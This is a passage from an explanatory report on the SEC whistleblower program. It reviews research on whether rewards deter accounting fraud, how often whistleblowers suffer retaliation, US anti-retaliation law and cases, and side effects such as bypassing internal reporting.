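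*Hijacking the Moral Imperative*, an experiment on rewards for reporting fraud, also found that in certain contexts an incentive program led to less reporting than no program. ASIS's *Whistleblowing Money v. Motivation* (2018), a trade magazine article on this kind of crowding out, notes that some programs pay only above a minimum, such as the $2 million that must be in dispute before the Internal Revenue Service pays. Thresholds like this one and the SEC's $1 million minimum could plausibly do harm if employees who find a smaller fraud conclude that the authorities don't care about it.

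Crowding out probably matters most when the reward is small, since a large reward can make up for the moral motive it displaces. Schmolke and Utikal cite a survey experiment by Feldman and Lobel (2010) that is consistent with this. People who already felt strongly about reporting gave similar answers whatever the law offered, while those with weaker feelings were most willing to report when the reward or the fine was high. If so, a modest payment is the worst choice, because it may offend people with strong feelings without persuading the others. The SEC's old bounty for insider trading paid small awards, so it may have had this weakness as well as the administrative ones.

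Rewards could also attract bad reports, since sending a tip takes little effort and might earn a fortune. Bigus and Momsen (2023) review the economic theory and conclude that rewards give people stronger reasons to expose misconduct but may have unwanted side effects. They add that protection from retaliation can also encourage weak claims, for instance from an employee who expects to be dismissed anyway. The field evidence is fairly reassuring, because neither the American suits nor the Afghan reports got worse when people stood to earn more. But a False Claims Act whistleblower has to go to court, usually with a lawyer who is paid only if the case succeeds and therefore turns weak cases away. By contrast, anyone can fill in the SEC's form, and the agency does receive many useless tips.

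### The British debate

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority looked at the American programs and advised against copying them. Their reply to Parliament, *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (2014), followed a request for research from Parliament's commission on banking standards. According to IR Magazine's *UK regulators recommend against creating whistleblower rewards program*, the regulators argued that rewards would be expensive, would undermine companies' own reporting systems, and might encourage malicious reports or tempt employees to entrap colleagues. They also objected to paying people "for performing what is arguably their regulatory duty".

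The UK regulators' main factual claim was that there was no evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of reports. They added that "no more than a handful" of whistleblowers had received money under the new American regime, as Out-Law's *UK financial services regulators rule out payments for whistleblowers* reported. This was true but showed little, because the SEC had paid its first award less than two years earlier. Butler and colleagues call the first claim incorrect because the healthcare comparison was published in 2010. The regulators could fairly have called that evidence thin, since it rested on 17 cases, but they were wrong to say there was none. The study of court rulings, which is stronger, came out seven years after their note.

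The argument about duty has more support from the evidence. In Schmolke and Utikal's experiment, telling people that they had to report made them more likely to do so, and it cost nothing. A regulator could try that first, but an instruction doesn't compensate employees who lose their jobs for obeying it.

In 2016 Ontario's securities commission introduced rewards for whistleblowers, while Quebec's declined to because it saw "not enough evidence to show that money generated more or better tips".

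Opinion in Britain has since moved towards rewards. The competition authority already offered money for information about cartels when the financial regulators wrote their note. In 2024 the Royal United Services Institute, a defence and security think tank, published a report in favour of paying people who expose economic crime. In November 2025 the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, launched a scheme modelled on the American ones. It offers informants between 15% and 30% of the extra tax collected in cases worth at least £1.5 million. The scheme does not reward someone who reports misleading company accounts to the Financial Conduct Authority unless the company also underpaid its tax.

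## Has the program improved enforcement and deterred fraud?

The program has probably deterred some accounting fraud at American companies, though the best estimate of the effect relies on an indirect measure. Whistleblowers also seem to help regulators win heavier penalties, but the main study of this covers employees who came forward before the SEC began paying for reports of accounting fraud.

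A whistleblower program has two goals, improving enforcement and deterring fraud, and it could succeed at one and fail at the other. Enforcement deals with fraud that has already happened, while deterrence means that people commit less of it.

### Why counting cases cannot measure deterrence

The number of frauds detected equals the number committed multiplied by the share detected. A good whistleblower program should reduce the number committed and increase the share detected, so the number detected could rise or fall.

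Dyck and colleagues estimate that a third of fraud is normally detected, so if companies commit 100 frauds a year, about 33 are detected. If a new program cut the number of frauds to 80 but raised the detection rate to 45%, 36 would be detected. Someone looking only at detected cases would think fraud had risen slightly, even though it had fallen by a fifth.

A fall in enforcement actions is also ambiguous evidence about fraud. The SEC brought fewer than half as many actions in FY2026 as in FY2023, but this does not show that fraud fell by half.

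Researchers therefore need a measure that changes with the amount of fraud, whether or not anyone catches it, and most use warning signs in companies' published accounts. They also need to know what would have happened without the program, which is hard because it took effect for all American public companies at almost the same time, alongside the rest of Dodd-Frank and during the recovery from a financial crisis.

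### Penalties in cases with a whistleblower

In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, Call, Martin and colleagues (2018) studied cases that the SEC and the Department of Justice had brought over false financial reporting since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. They identified the cases involving a whistleblower partly from 934 complaints to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) from 2002 to 2010, which they obtained through a freedom of information request. OSHA, part of the Department of Labor, handles retaliation complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley and must pass the allegations on to the SEC.

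Penalties were much heavier in cases with a whistleblower. According to ASU News' *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017), the estimated penalty for the company was $30.5 million with a whistleblower and $8.7 million without one. Penalties for employees were $69.4 million with a whistleblower and $22.8 million without one, and prison sentences were 41.9 months compared with 22.5 months. Regulators also started proceedings sooner in whistleblower cases.

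The study's dollar estimates have changed a lot between versions. American University's *Benefits of Whistleblower Programs Outweigh Costs* (2014) gave figures from an early draft, and Call, Martin and colleagues (2015) gave figures from a later one in *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*.

| Version | Extra penalty for the company | Extra penalty for employees | Extra time in prison |
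|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 draft | $92.9 million | $56.5 million | about 27 months |
| 2015 draft | $77.0 million | $39.3 million | 21.6 months |
| Published version | $21.8 million | $46.6 million | 19.4 months |

The samples differ, since the 2015 draft's data went back to 1978, and a few very large penalties can dominate an average. The researchers advise caution about the size of the estimates for this reason. The prison figures have been steadier and are probably more reliable.

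The 2015 draft also found that cases with a whistleblower took about 10 months longer overall. Regulators could still have started proceedings sooner in these cases, because a whistleblower can supply enough evidence to open a case quickly and then give investigators more to follow up.

### Do whistleblowers simply join stronger cases?

Most of the whistleblowers in the study did not expose the fraud. The researchers classified 135 of the 148 whistleblowing cases as coming after regulators had started asking questions. They dated cases by the OSHA complaint, so some of the 135 whistleblowers may have come forward earlier than the study shows. An employee might have told the SEC about the fraud months before suffering retaliation and complaining to OSHA about it.

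The larger problem is that a serious fraud could produce both a whistleblower and a heavy penalty. More employees are likely to know about it, and frightened managers may retaliate more harshly. The case would appear in the data with an OSHA complaint and a long prison sentence, even if the employee told investigators nothing useful. Call and colleagues could not observe whether the SEC or the Department of Justice used any of the whistleblowers' allegations.

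The 2015 draft controls for how long the fraud lasted, how far the share price fell when it came out, how many top executives the authorities named, and whether the company misled its auditor or cooperated with regulators. It also reweights the cases so that those with and without a whistleblower look similar on measured characteristics. After these adjustments, sentences were still more than 25 months longer with a whistleblower. But no such adjustment can account for how good the evidence was before the whistleblower appeared, because outsiders cannot see it.

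Part of the effect is probably real. Documents often leave it unclear what a manager knew, and a colleague who was in the room can settle the question. But I expect the true effect on company penalties to be well below the three-and-a-half-fold gap in the published figures.

The study is also biased in the other direction. It includes only frauds that led to an enforcement action with or without a whistleblower, so it does not measure the benefit of cases that would not have been brought without a tip.

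Call and colleagues did not aim to test any particular program, and nobody outside the SEC can repeat their comparison for award recipients, because the agency does not disclose which cases used a tip. Jochnowitz, Singer and Birjandi, lawyers at Outten & Golden, lacked this information when they analysed about 3,149 SEC actions from 2011 to 2025 with sanctions above $1 million. Actions involving poor record-keeping accounted for about 60% of the $55.8 billion in sanctions, and insider trading for about 1.2%. The lawyers suspect that tips lead the SEC to focus on misconduct that leaves evidence in a company's internal records.

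The researchers acknowledge that their data, which start in 2011, cannot show whether the SEC's priorities changed when the program began. About $5.8 billion of the sanctions also came from cases over financial firms' use of private messaging apps, and the SEC typically finds such cases through its own examinations.

### Companies that were new to paid whistleblowers

Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, used state pension funds to find a comparison group. A state can lose money when a company deceives its investors and the state's pension fund owns shares in it. Under the broader state versions of the False Claims Act, a person who exposes accounting fraud at such a company may therefore be able to claim a reward. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had a broad law, 11 states had one limited to Medicaid fraud, and 22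 had none.

Some companies faced the threat of paid whistleblowers before the SEC program began, because a pension fund from a state with a broad whistleblower law owned their shares. Dodd-Frank should have changed less for these companies, so Berger and Lee used them as the comparison group and tested whether companies newly exposed to the threat improved more.

This method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose, using invented figures, that the average fraud risk score fell from 1.00 to 0.80 at newly exposed companies after 2011 and from 0.90 to 0.87 at the comparison companies. Something other than the program, such as a better economy, may explain the comparison companies' fall of 0.03, and it presumably affected both groups. Subtracting 0.03 from the newly exposed companies' fall of 0.20 leaves 0.17 as the estimated effect of the program. The estimate is right only if both groups'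 scores would have changed by the same amount without the program.

Berger and Lee measured fraud risk with the F-score, which Patricia Dechow and colleagues published in 2011. The score uses warning signs such as unusual accounting entries, business performance and the raising of new money to estimate the risk that a company has misstated its accounts. According to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work*, the analysis covered more than 1,800 companies from 2008 to 2014. The estimated likelihood of fraud at newly exposed companies fell by 12% to 22% relative to the comparison group, depending on the statistical model.

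Berger and Lee also make a rough estimate of the program's effect by applying the middle of their range, 17%, to an earlier estimate by Dyck and colleagues that 11.2% of large listed companies are committing fraud. This implies that the program keeps about 19 in every 1,000 large companies from committing fraud. With the later estimate of 10%, it would be 17.

This calculation treats a 17% fall in the F-score as a 17% fall in fraud, which may not be right. The F-score would also fall if honest managers who feared a whistleblower chose more cautious accounting, or if dishonest ones switched to frauds that leave fewer traces in the accounts.

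The comparison between the two groups also depends on managers having noticed that state laws could reward people who exposed accounting fraud. If they had barely noticed, Dodd-Frank was equally new to both groups, and something else must explain the gap between them. But Berger and Lee found that the likelihood of fraud fell by 11.5% when companies first became exposed to a broad state law, and fell more where the law offered whistleblowers more money, which suggests that managers had noticed.

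The state-law result is less secure than the main one. In an earlier doctoral dissertation, Lee put the fall at 7%. States also passed their laws in different years, and Baker, Larcker and Wang (2022) explain in *How Much Should We Trust Staggered Difference-In-Differences Estimates?* that this can bias the standard method. The method may compare companies that came under a law later with companies that came under one early, even though the early group is still responding to its own law. The SEC program mostly avoids this problem because it started on a single date. But its comparison companies had already come under state laws, and if they were still improving because of those laws, Berger and Lee would have underestimated the program's effect.

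Berger and Lee found no effect of the program on audit fees, so companies do not seem to have responded by buying more audit work, and auditors do not seem to have charged more for the added risk. But Lee and Qin found that companies paid significantly higher audit fees when someone had actually made a whistleblowing allegation to a regulator, whether or not it had substance.

### Other evidence of deterrence

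Using data from 2006 to 2014, Wiedman and Zhu reported that abnormal accruals at American companies were about 11% lower after the program started (*Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). Accruals are amounts a company records before the cash changes hands, such as sales on credit. Managers have some discretion over them, so unusually large or small accruals can be a sign of aggressive accounting.

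A simple before-and-after comparison is weak because the "before" years include the financial crisis. Wiedman and Zhu therefore added two comparisons. The improvement was significantly greater at American companies than at Canadian ones, and healthcare companies, which already faced whistleblowers under the False Claims Act, showed no significant improvement. The healthcare result is less convincing than it sounds because the Act does not protect investors. A hospital group that deceived only its investors was newly exposed to whistleblowers in 2011, just as companies in other industries were.

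The published version, *The deterrent effect of the SEC Whistleblower Program* (Wiedman and Zhu, 2023), found that the likelihood of fraud fell more at companies with weak internal reporting systems, whose employees had the most reason to go straight to the SEC. Wiedman and Zhu attribute the improvement to better internal whistleblower programs and more capable audit committee members, which fits the idea that managers tried to find problems before the SEC did.

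Investors seem to have expected something similar. *A Lobbying Approach to Evaluating the Whistleblower Provisions* (Baloria, Marquardt and Wiedman, 2015) compared share prices around 21 events leading up to the final rules and found that American companies did significantly better than foreign ones. But many other things affected share prices between 2009 and 2011, so I would give this little weight next to the accounting studies.

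*The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (Wilde, 2017) examined 317 public companies whose employees had filed retaliation complaints with OSHA between 2003 and 2010, according to POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*. Misreporting and aggressive tax planning fell at these companies compared with similar ones, and the effect lasted for at least two years after the year of the allegation. Some of the improvement might have happened anyway, since employees tend to complain when things are unusually bad. The result also concerns companies that had already had a whistleblower, while the SEC program is supposed to deter fraud at companies that have never had one.

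Insider trading is harder to deter this way because one person can do it alone and leave little evidence. *The Deterrent Effect of Whistleblowing on Insider Trading* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) describes a study that examines the profits executives make when they buy their own company's shares. If executives became more afraid of whistleblowers after Dodd-Frank, those profits should have fallen most at the companies most sensitive to the program. This measure is useful because it does not depend on the companies' accounts or on anyone being caught.

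Workplace safety offers a more direct measure of harm, because an injury is a harm whether or not an inspector visits. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, used a cutoff rule that determined which safety violations OSHA publicised. After a press release, whistleblower tips rose by about 15% at nearby facilities in the same industry, and the extra tips led to more inspections and fewer injuries. However, a press release might also frighten nearby managers into improving safety before anyone sends a tip, so tips may not explain the whole drop in injuries.

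### Foreign companies that moved their accountants

The main contrary evidence comes from Lin, Song and Wang (2025), in *Whistleblowing and Regulatory Arbitrage in Labor*. They compared foreign companies with American operations that were registered with the SEC, which the program covers, with those that were not, between 2005 and 2015. After the program started, the registered companies cut the number of their US-based accountants by 7% relative to the others. Their other American staff and American sales did not change significantly.

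The companies cut accounting staff mainly by hiring fewer new accountants. They also kept more of their senior accountants, who knew the most and could have done the most damage if they left angry. The cuts were larger at companies more exposed to corruption and at those without links to countries that had agreed to share information with the SEC. Ordinary cost-cutting does not easily explain this pattern.

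Financial reporting at the registered companies got worse, according to measures including the F-score that Berger and Lee used. Lin and colleagues call this evidence suggestive and argue that it complements the American findings, because a US-based company cannot easily move its accountants out of the SEC's reach.

SEC investigations of the registered foreign companies also fell, from 2.05% of company-years before the program to 0.96% afterwards. This could mean that the program deterred fraud, but since the companies' accounts got worse, it could equally mean that they had become better at hiding it.

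*The Negative Externality of Whistleblower Protection Legislation for Investor Welfare*, a study of OECD countries, found that the risk of a sudden crash in a company's share price rose after countries adopted whistleblower protection laws. These laws protect whistleblowers but do not necessarily pay them. Crashes could also become more common simply because more hidden fraud comes out.

Lin and colleagues cite only two studies of how the program affected reporting at American companies, one by Berger and Lee and the other by Wiedman and Zhu. Both are favourable, but they infer fraud from published accounts, and two such studies are fairly limited evidence for a firm conclusion.

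### If awards and enforcement fall

The link between whistleblowers and heavier penalties should persist even if awards fall, since most of the employees in that study came forward with no prospect of an award. It may even become more important, since Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* suggests that agencies with fewer staff may rely more on whistleblowers for leads. But an agency still needs investigators to turn a lead into a case.

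Deterrence depends on what managers expect. Berger and Lee's data end in 2014, and Call and colleagues note that only 34 people had received awards by the time of the SEC's 2016 report to Congress. With so few awards paid, managers must have been responding mainly to the prospect of large ones. One poor year of payments might not change their behaviour much, although headlines such as *SEC’s Whistleblower Program At Six-Year Low* (O'Malley, 2025) could gradually persuade them that the threat has faded.

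A long decline in enforcement would matter more, because fewer tips would lead to awards unless the staff gave priority to cases that start with tips. Berger and Lee found that state laws deterred more fraud when they offered more money, which suggests that fewer awards would weaken deterrence. Better hotlines and stronger audit committees would probably last for some years, but companies would have less reason to keep paying for them.

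## What happens to employees who report?

Many employees who report fraud lose their jobs or suffer other retaliation, though the most often quoted figure comes from very few cases. American law forbids retaliation, but a claim can take years, and the strongest protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC.

### How common retaliation is

The figure usually cited comes from a study by Dyck and colleagues of 27 cases in which employees exposed a fraud. In 14 of the 17 cases with a named whistleblower (82%), the employee lost the job, quit under pressure or had their duties sharply changed. Some employees faced other hardships too. Jim Alderson, who exposed the hospital company Quorum, moved between five towns in the next ten years. Ted Beatty, a trainee at the energy company Dynegy, could not find another job, and someone broke into his home.

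In the other ten cases, or 37%, the whistleblower's name never came out. The economists give 45% in their introduction, but this does not match their list. Either way, many employees evidently thought being known as a whistleblower would hurt them. Journalists, by contrast, put their names to 75% of the stories that exposed a fraud, and their careers then went better than those of comparable colleagues.

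Some of the 14 cases are not clearly retaliation. Weston Smith, a vice president at HealthSouth, lost his job but also went to prison for his part in the fraud. Carl Vogel, the new chief executive of the telecoms company ICG, resigned after forcing it to disclose its problems and was running another company within a year. But the economists did not count William Kerley, the finance chief of JDN Realty, who won $2.3 million after suing for wrongful dismissal. Removing Smith and Vogel and adding Kerley would give 13 cases out of 17, or 76%.

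A larger problem is that retaliation can itself make a name public, because employees who lose their jobs often sue. The ten unnamed whistleblowers may have escaped retaliation because nobody identified them. The retaliation rate across the 27 cases would be 52% if all ten escaped it and 89% if none did.

Wrongful dismissal suits followed in 29% of the named cases, but Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether the company had fired the employee for complaining or the employee had exposed the company out of anger at being fired. The figure could therefore overstate retaliation. The data could also understate it, because employees who expected the worst treatment probably kept quiet.

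Surveys of ordinary workers give a much lower rate of retaliation. CFA Institute's *Retaliation against Whistle-Blowers* (2012) summarises a 2011 survey in which 45% of American workers had seen wrongdoing at work. Of those, 65% reported it, and 22% of those who did said they suffered retaliation. The survey covered every kind of wrongdoing, much of it presumably less threatening to senior managers than securities fraud. Among the witnesses who stayed silent, 46% cited fear of retaliation. So about 16% of all witnesses stayed silent at least partly from fear, slightly more than the 14% who reported and said they suffered retaliation.

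The best evidence on serious fraud comes from the False Claims Act suits that Dey and colleagues studied. They read the complaints of 897 employees who had first raised the problem inside the company. Companies fired 37% of these employees, harassed 16%, threatened 10% and demoted 6%, according to their complaints, while another 7% quit. About a fifth suffered no retaliation. The companies had ignored the original concern in 60% of cases and opened an internal investigation in only 6%.

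These employees were suing, so they had a reason to make their treatment sound as bad as possible. The sample also leaves out people who went straight to the government, whom the company may not have been able to identify, and people who complained internally, faced retaliation and never sued. The sample is still far larger than the sample of 17, and it suggests that a majority of employees who complain about serious fraud and then sue suffer some retaliation, and that well over a third lose their jobs.

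### The cost over the following years

Most of these whistleblowers found work again. Dey and colleagues located online career profiles for 89 of them, who took an average of 1.1 years to start their next job. The new job was at least as good as the old one for 52% and worse for 10%, while 21% became self-employed. About a third changed industry.

To estimate the effect on income, the researchers matched 86 whistleblowers with colleagues of similar age and position at the same companies. The whistleblowers' incomes fell by 7.3% to 8.6% relative to their colleagues', or $5,500 to $6,500 a year, and the gap was still there ten years later. The whistleblowers were also more likely to face court judgments and claims on their property, mainly in the first year, but no more likely to go bankrupt or divorce.

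The income figures are indirect because the researchers used the median income of the neighbourhood where each person lived. Someone who takes a large pay cut but stays in the same house would show no loss. The method also does not measure damage to mental health.

The economists conclude that the expected reward of about $140,000 largely offsets the financial harm. This looks too optimistic for someone who loses a job. The average income in their data before the suits was $75,000, so 1.1 years without work would cost about $82,000. Earning $6,500 less a year for another nine years would bring the loss to around $141,000, before any legal fees. The average reward would roughly cover that loss, but most whistleblowers receive no reward.

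### Unemployment benefits and stock options

If fear of losing a job keeps people quiet, more of them should report when losing it costs less. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested this with large increases in unemployment benefits. When benefits rose, employees filed more workplace safety complaints, which led the regulator to find more violations and impose more penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints had merit. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation seemed most likely, such as those with poor employee relations and weak internal controls. In the reporting inequality, the higher benefits reduced C, the cost of retaliation.

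Dahl and Knepper (2021), in *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, studied a change in the opposite direction. After North Carolina halved its unemployment program, the selectivity of sexual harassment charges rose by more than 30%, which suggests that people with less clear-cut cases had stopped coming forward.

Unemployment benefits matter most to people on modest wages. They would replace little of a finance director's pay, so they could have a much smaller effect on reports of accounting fraud. The effect might be larger for a payroll clerk or a junior accountant, who may see the same false entries.

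Companies can also give employees a financial reason to stay silent. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) found that companies granted ordinary employees more stock options while misreporting their accounts than they did in other years, and more than similar companies did. Fortune (2017) puts the increase at 14%, based on 663 companies that faced litigation over misreporting between 1996 and 2011. Misreporting companies that granted more options were more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations.

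A stock option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, so when the share price falls, the option's value falls by a larger percentage. Suppose an employee can buy 1,000 shares at $20 when the market price is $30. Exercising the options now would bring in $10,000. If someone exposes a fraud and the share price falls by 20%, to $24, that gain shrinks by 60%, to $4,000, even if the employee is never fired or suspected of reporting it.

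Options give employees a reason to stay quiet whatever managers intend, but it is less clear that managers grant them for that purpose. Fast-growing companies may both rely on options to pay staff and be under more pressure to inflate their results. Employees may also be more willing to accept options while false accounts are pushing up the share price. A published reply, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, calls the evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects.

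### Two laws against retaliation

An employee who suffers retaliation for reporting securities fraud may have a claim under Sarbanes-Oxley, Dodd-Frank or both.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the employee must have told | A supervisor, a federal agency or Congress | The SEC |
| Which employers it covers | Mainly public companies | Any employer |
| Where the claim starts | Department of Labor | Federal court |
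| Usual time limit | 180 days | Six years |
| Lost pay | Paid once | Paid double |

In 2018, the Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation does not cover employees who report only inside their companies. Paul Somers had sued Digital Realty, a property company that dismissed him after he complained to senior managers. He had not told the SEC, but he relied on an SEC rule that extended the protection to internal reports. The Court ruled against him because Section 922 defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the SEC.

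National Law Review calls the decision "immensely consequential" because so many employees go to a supervisor or compliance office first. Sarbanes-Oxley still protects those who work for public companies, but they can lose their claim if they miss a deadline of about six months. An employee of a private investment firm who tells only the boss may have no federal protection.

The decision is also hard to reconcile with the award rules, which give an employee who reports internally 120 days to go to the SEC. If the company fires the employee on day 60, before the employee has reported to the SEC, Dodd-Frank's retaliation remedies do not apply. The safest course is to report to the SEC before telling anyone at work, or on the same day.

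### What an employee must prove

Zuckerman Law's *Whistleblower Rewards and Protections Wiki*, written by a firm that represents whistleblowers, sets out the four things an employee has to show under Sarbanes-Oxley:

1. The employee made a report that the law protects.
2. The company knew about it.
3. The employee suffered an unfavourable action, such as dismissal.
4. The report was a "contributing factor" in that action.

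The employee needs only a reasonable belief that someone committed fraud, not proof. If the employee shows all four things, the company can still win by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have treated the employee the same way without the report.

Most of the argument is about the fourth step. Trevor Murray, who wrote research on mortgage securities for the bank UBS, complained to his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant it. UBS dismissed him, and he sued. A jury found in his favour, and the judge awarded him legal costs. But in 2022 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, threw out the verdict because the trial court had not required Murray to prove that UBS meant to retaliate.

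The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in February 2024. The Court held that employees need not prove "retaliatory intent", according to ABA Banking Journal. This matters because managers rarely record that they are firing someone out of revenge, and a manager who bears no grudge could still dismiss a whistleblower because clients had become nervous. In Haynes Boone's *Gottschall in Legal Dive* (2024), the lawyer Kurt Gottschall called the ruling "a game changer for whistleblowers".

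It did not settle Murray's own case. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. In February 2025 the Second Circuit threw out the verdict again because of that wording. Judge Michael Park wrote that a factor must "actually cause or help cause" the dismissal (Insurance Journal, 2025). UBS therefore did not have to pay the $903,300 verdict or $1.77 million in legal bills.

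The court's objection was reasonable, because a juror could have read the instruction as asking whether complaints like Murray's generally lead to dismissals, rather than whether his did. But Murray argued in his Supreme Court petition, *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2025), that eight other appeals courts accept the broader definition. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 24 November 2025. His lawyer noted in Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower’s Jury Award* (2025) that eight years had passed since the first trial. Employees in New York, where much of the financial industry works, now face a somewhat harder test than employees in most of the country.

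### Agreements that keep employees quiet

A company can also discourage reports through the contracts employees sign. Under SEC Rule 21F-17, no one may impede a person from contacting the agency about a possible violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC does not have to show that the agreement silenced anyone.

The penalties have varied widely. In the first case, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 for warning witnesses in internal investigations that it could discipline them if they discussed the matter without permission. In 2023 the investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million over agreements with new and departing employees. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million over agreements that discouraged clients rather than employees from approaching the SEC. The rule also covers private companies. In October 2023 the employment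 law firm Ogletree Deakins reported that one had been fined over separation agreements that restricted whistleblower awards.

Enforcement then almost stopped. On 22 May 2026 the SEC announced a settlement with the retailer Foot Locker, which had required departing employees to give up any right to an SEC award. Regulatory Oversight, a legal blog, notes that this was the first such case since Paul Atkins became chairman in April 2025. Such a waiver leaves employees free to talk to the SEC but removes their financial incentive to do so.

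Regulatory Oversight describes the case as a sign of "clear continuity" with the previous chairman, Gary Gensler, whose SEC brought many such cases. One case in 13 months is weak evidence of continuity, although it shows that the SEC still uses the rule. The gap was also part of the general slowdown in SEC enforcement. In its report on FY2025, the SEC did not discuss retaliation or Rule 21F-17 cases. It mentioned only that some recipients of a shared award of about $12 million had "suffered hardships" because they reported.

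### The SEC Whistleblower Reform Act

Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, reintroduced a bill in March 2025 that would undo the *Digital Realty* decision. That bill, the U.S. Senate's *SEC Whistleblower Reform Act of 2025* (2025), would extend Dodd-Frank's protection to people who report a possible violation to a supervisor or someone else in authority. An employee who faced retaliation after telling only the boss could then sue directly in court for double back pay.

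According to LegisTrack's *SEC Whistleblower Reform Act of 2025* (2025), the bill would also require the SEC to decide award claims faster, guarantee a jury trial in retaliation cases, and stop employers from using contracts signed in advance to force these disputes into private arbitration. Sarbanes-Oxley already gives employees the last two protections.

The Senate sent the bill to its Banking Committee the day it was introduced, and Bill Sponsor's *SEC Whistleblower Reform Act of 2025* (2025) records no further action. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, and its sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

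### Awards compared with protection

An employee can win a retaliation claim even if the SEC pays no award because it dropped its case or collected nothing. But a successful claim mainly replaces lost pay, and it does little for someone whom no other company in the industry will hire.

Rewards also come late. In the False Claims Act cases, a quarter of the whistleblowers who won a reward waited more than five years for it. Only 12% of the cases involving fired employees ended in a settlement. These settlements averaged $8.3 million, which makes the expected reward about $200,000, but 88% of the fired employees received no reward. Employees with a mortgage also have to keep up the payments long before they know whether they will be rewarded.

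Researchers have not directly compared the effects of larger awards and better protection. But there is evidence that protection can work on its own. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, studied American states that barred employers from firing workers for whistleblowing or claiming injury compensation. They credit these rules with 14% of the fall in fatal workplace injury rates between 1979 and 1994, though they do not show how much of this came from whistleblowing. The protection in Sarbanes-Oxley had no visible effect in the few cases after its passage that Dyck and colleagues studied.

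A cautious employee might well value a modest payment soon after a dismissal more than a larger award several years later. The research on unemployment benefits also suggests this. Awards are still useful for well-paid employees, whose losses no benefit scheme would cover, and for people whose careers in the industry are over.

Secrecy is the only protection that can prevent retaliation altogether, because a company cannot easily punish an employee whose tip was anonymous. Anonymity offers less protection if only a few people knew about the fraud, or if the employee has already complained to a manager.

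## What are the costs and side effects of paying for tips?

The clearest costs of the SEC program are the staff time spent on poor tips and the share of each award that goes to lawyers. There is only weak evidence that bounties draw employees away from internal reporting, which was companies' loudest objection. Employees have some reason to let a fraud grow before they report it, though it is unclear how many wait.

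### Employees who bypass the company

When the SEC proposed its rules in November 2010, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and many large companies asked it to make internal reporting a condition of an award. They had spent years building the hotlines that Sarbanes-Oxley required, and they argued that an employee who could earn millions from the government would not bother with a hotline. The company might then learn of a problem only when it received a subpoena, long after it could have fixed the problem.

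The SEC refused, partly because some companies have poor reporting systems and some employees fear retaliation if they use them. It adopted the final rules in May 2011 by three votes to two. Troy Paredes, one of the dissenters, voted against the rules because they might harm internal compliance programs, according to *Going Dark(er)* by the law professor Alexander Platt (2023). A House bill that summer would have made most employees report internally first, but it never became law.

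The SEC encouraged internal reports rather than requiring them. It can pay a higher percentage to an employee who used the company's reporting system. It also gives the employee credit for what the company finds and passes on as a result. According to the SEC (2024), one person earned more than $37 million this way in July 2024.

An employee who reports internally first also has 120 days to file with the SEC and keep the date of the internal report. Suppose an accountant tells the compliance office about false invoices on 1 March, and a colleague sends the SEC the same facts on 1 April. If the accountant files Form TCR by 29 June, the SEC treats that tip as if it had arrived on 1 March, ahead of the colleague's. The accountant can therefore give the company almost four months to respond without losing an award to someone who goes to the SEC sooner.

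Most employees who win awards went to the company first. According to the SEC's annual reports for FY2014 to FY2021, which Platt collected, the share was never much below 80% and reached about 85% in FY2019. In most years the SEC also counted employees who had not reported the problem internally but understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew. It left them out in FY2014 and FY2020, and the share was still just over 80%, so counting them probably did not inflate the figure much.

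This evidence is weaker than it looks because it covers only people who won awards, and they had a reason to mention any internal report, since it could raise their award. Dey and colleagues' study of court rulings is a better test, and it showed no measurable drop in internal reporting when rewards were larger. Stubben and Welch's hotline data weakly suggest that some employees with accounting complaints may have switched to the SEC, but nothing suggests that many did.

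The companies' objection also holds only if they would act on an early warning. In the suits that Dey and colleagues read, companies had usually ignored the employee's original concern. Since the *Digital Realty* decision, employees have had to report to the SEC to gain Dodd-Frank's protection from retaliation, whether or not they want a bounty.

The SEC dropped the internal-reporting figure from its FY2022 report without explanation, and its FY2025 report also omits it. Companies and their critics therefore lack recent data on the question they argued about most in 2011.

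### Waiting for the fraud to grow

An employee can gain by letting a fraud grow, because an award is a share of what the SEC collects and there is no award for cases below the $1 million threshold.

Suppose a fund manager steals $200,000 a month, and the SEC recovers exactly what he has stolen up to the day someone reports him. An employee who reports him after three months, when he has taken $600,000, gets nothing. After six months the total is $1.2 million, and a 30% award would be $360,000. After two years the total is $4.8 million, and the same award rate would yield $1.44 million.

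The SEC can lower the percentage for unreasonable delay, but a sole whistleblower who qualifies must still get at least 10%. Even with the largest possible cut, from 30% to 10%, an employee still receives more by waiting if the recovery more than triples. In the example, the employee who waits two years would receive at least $480,000, rather than the $360,000 for reporting after six months.

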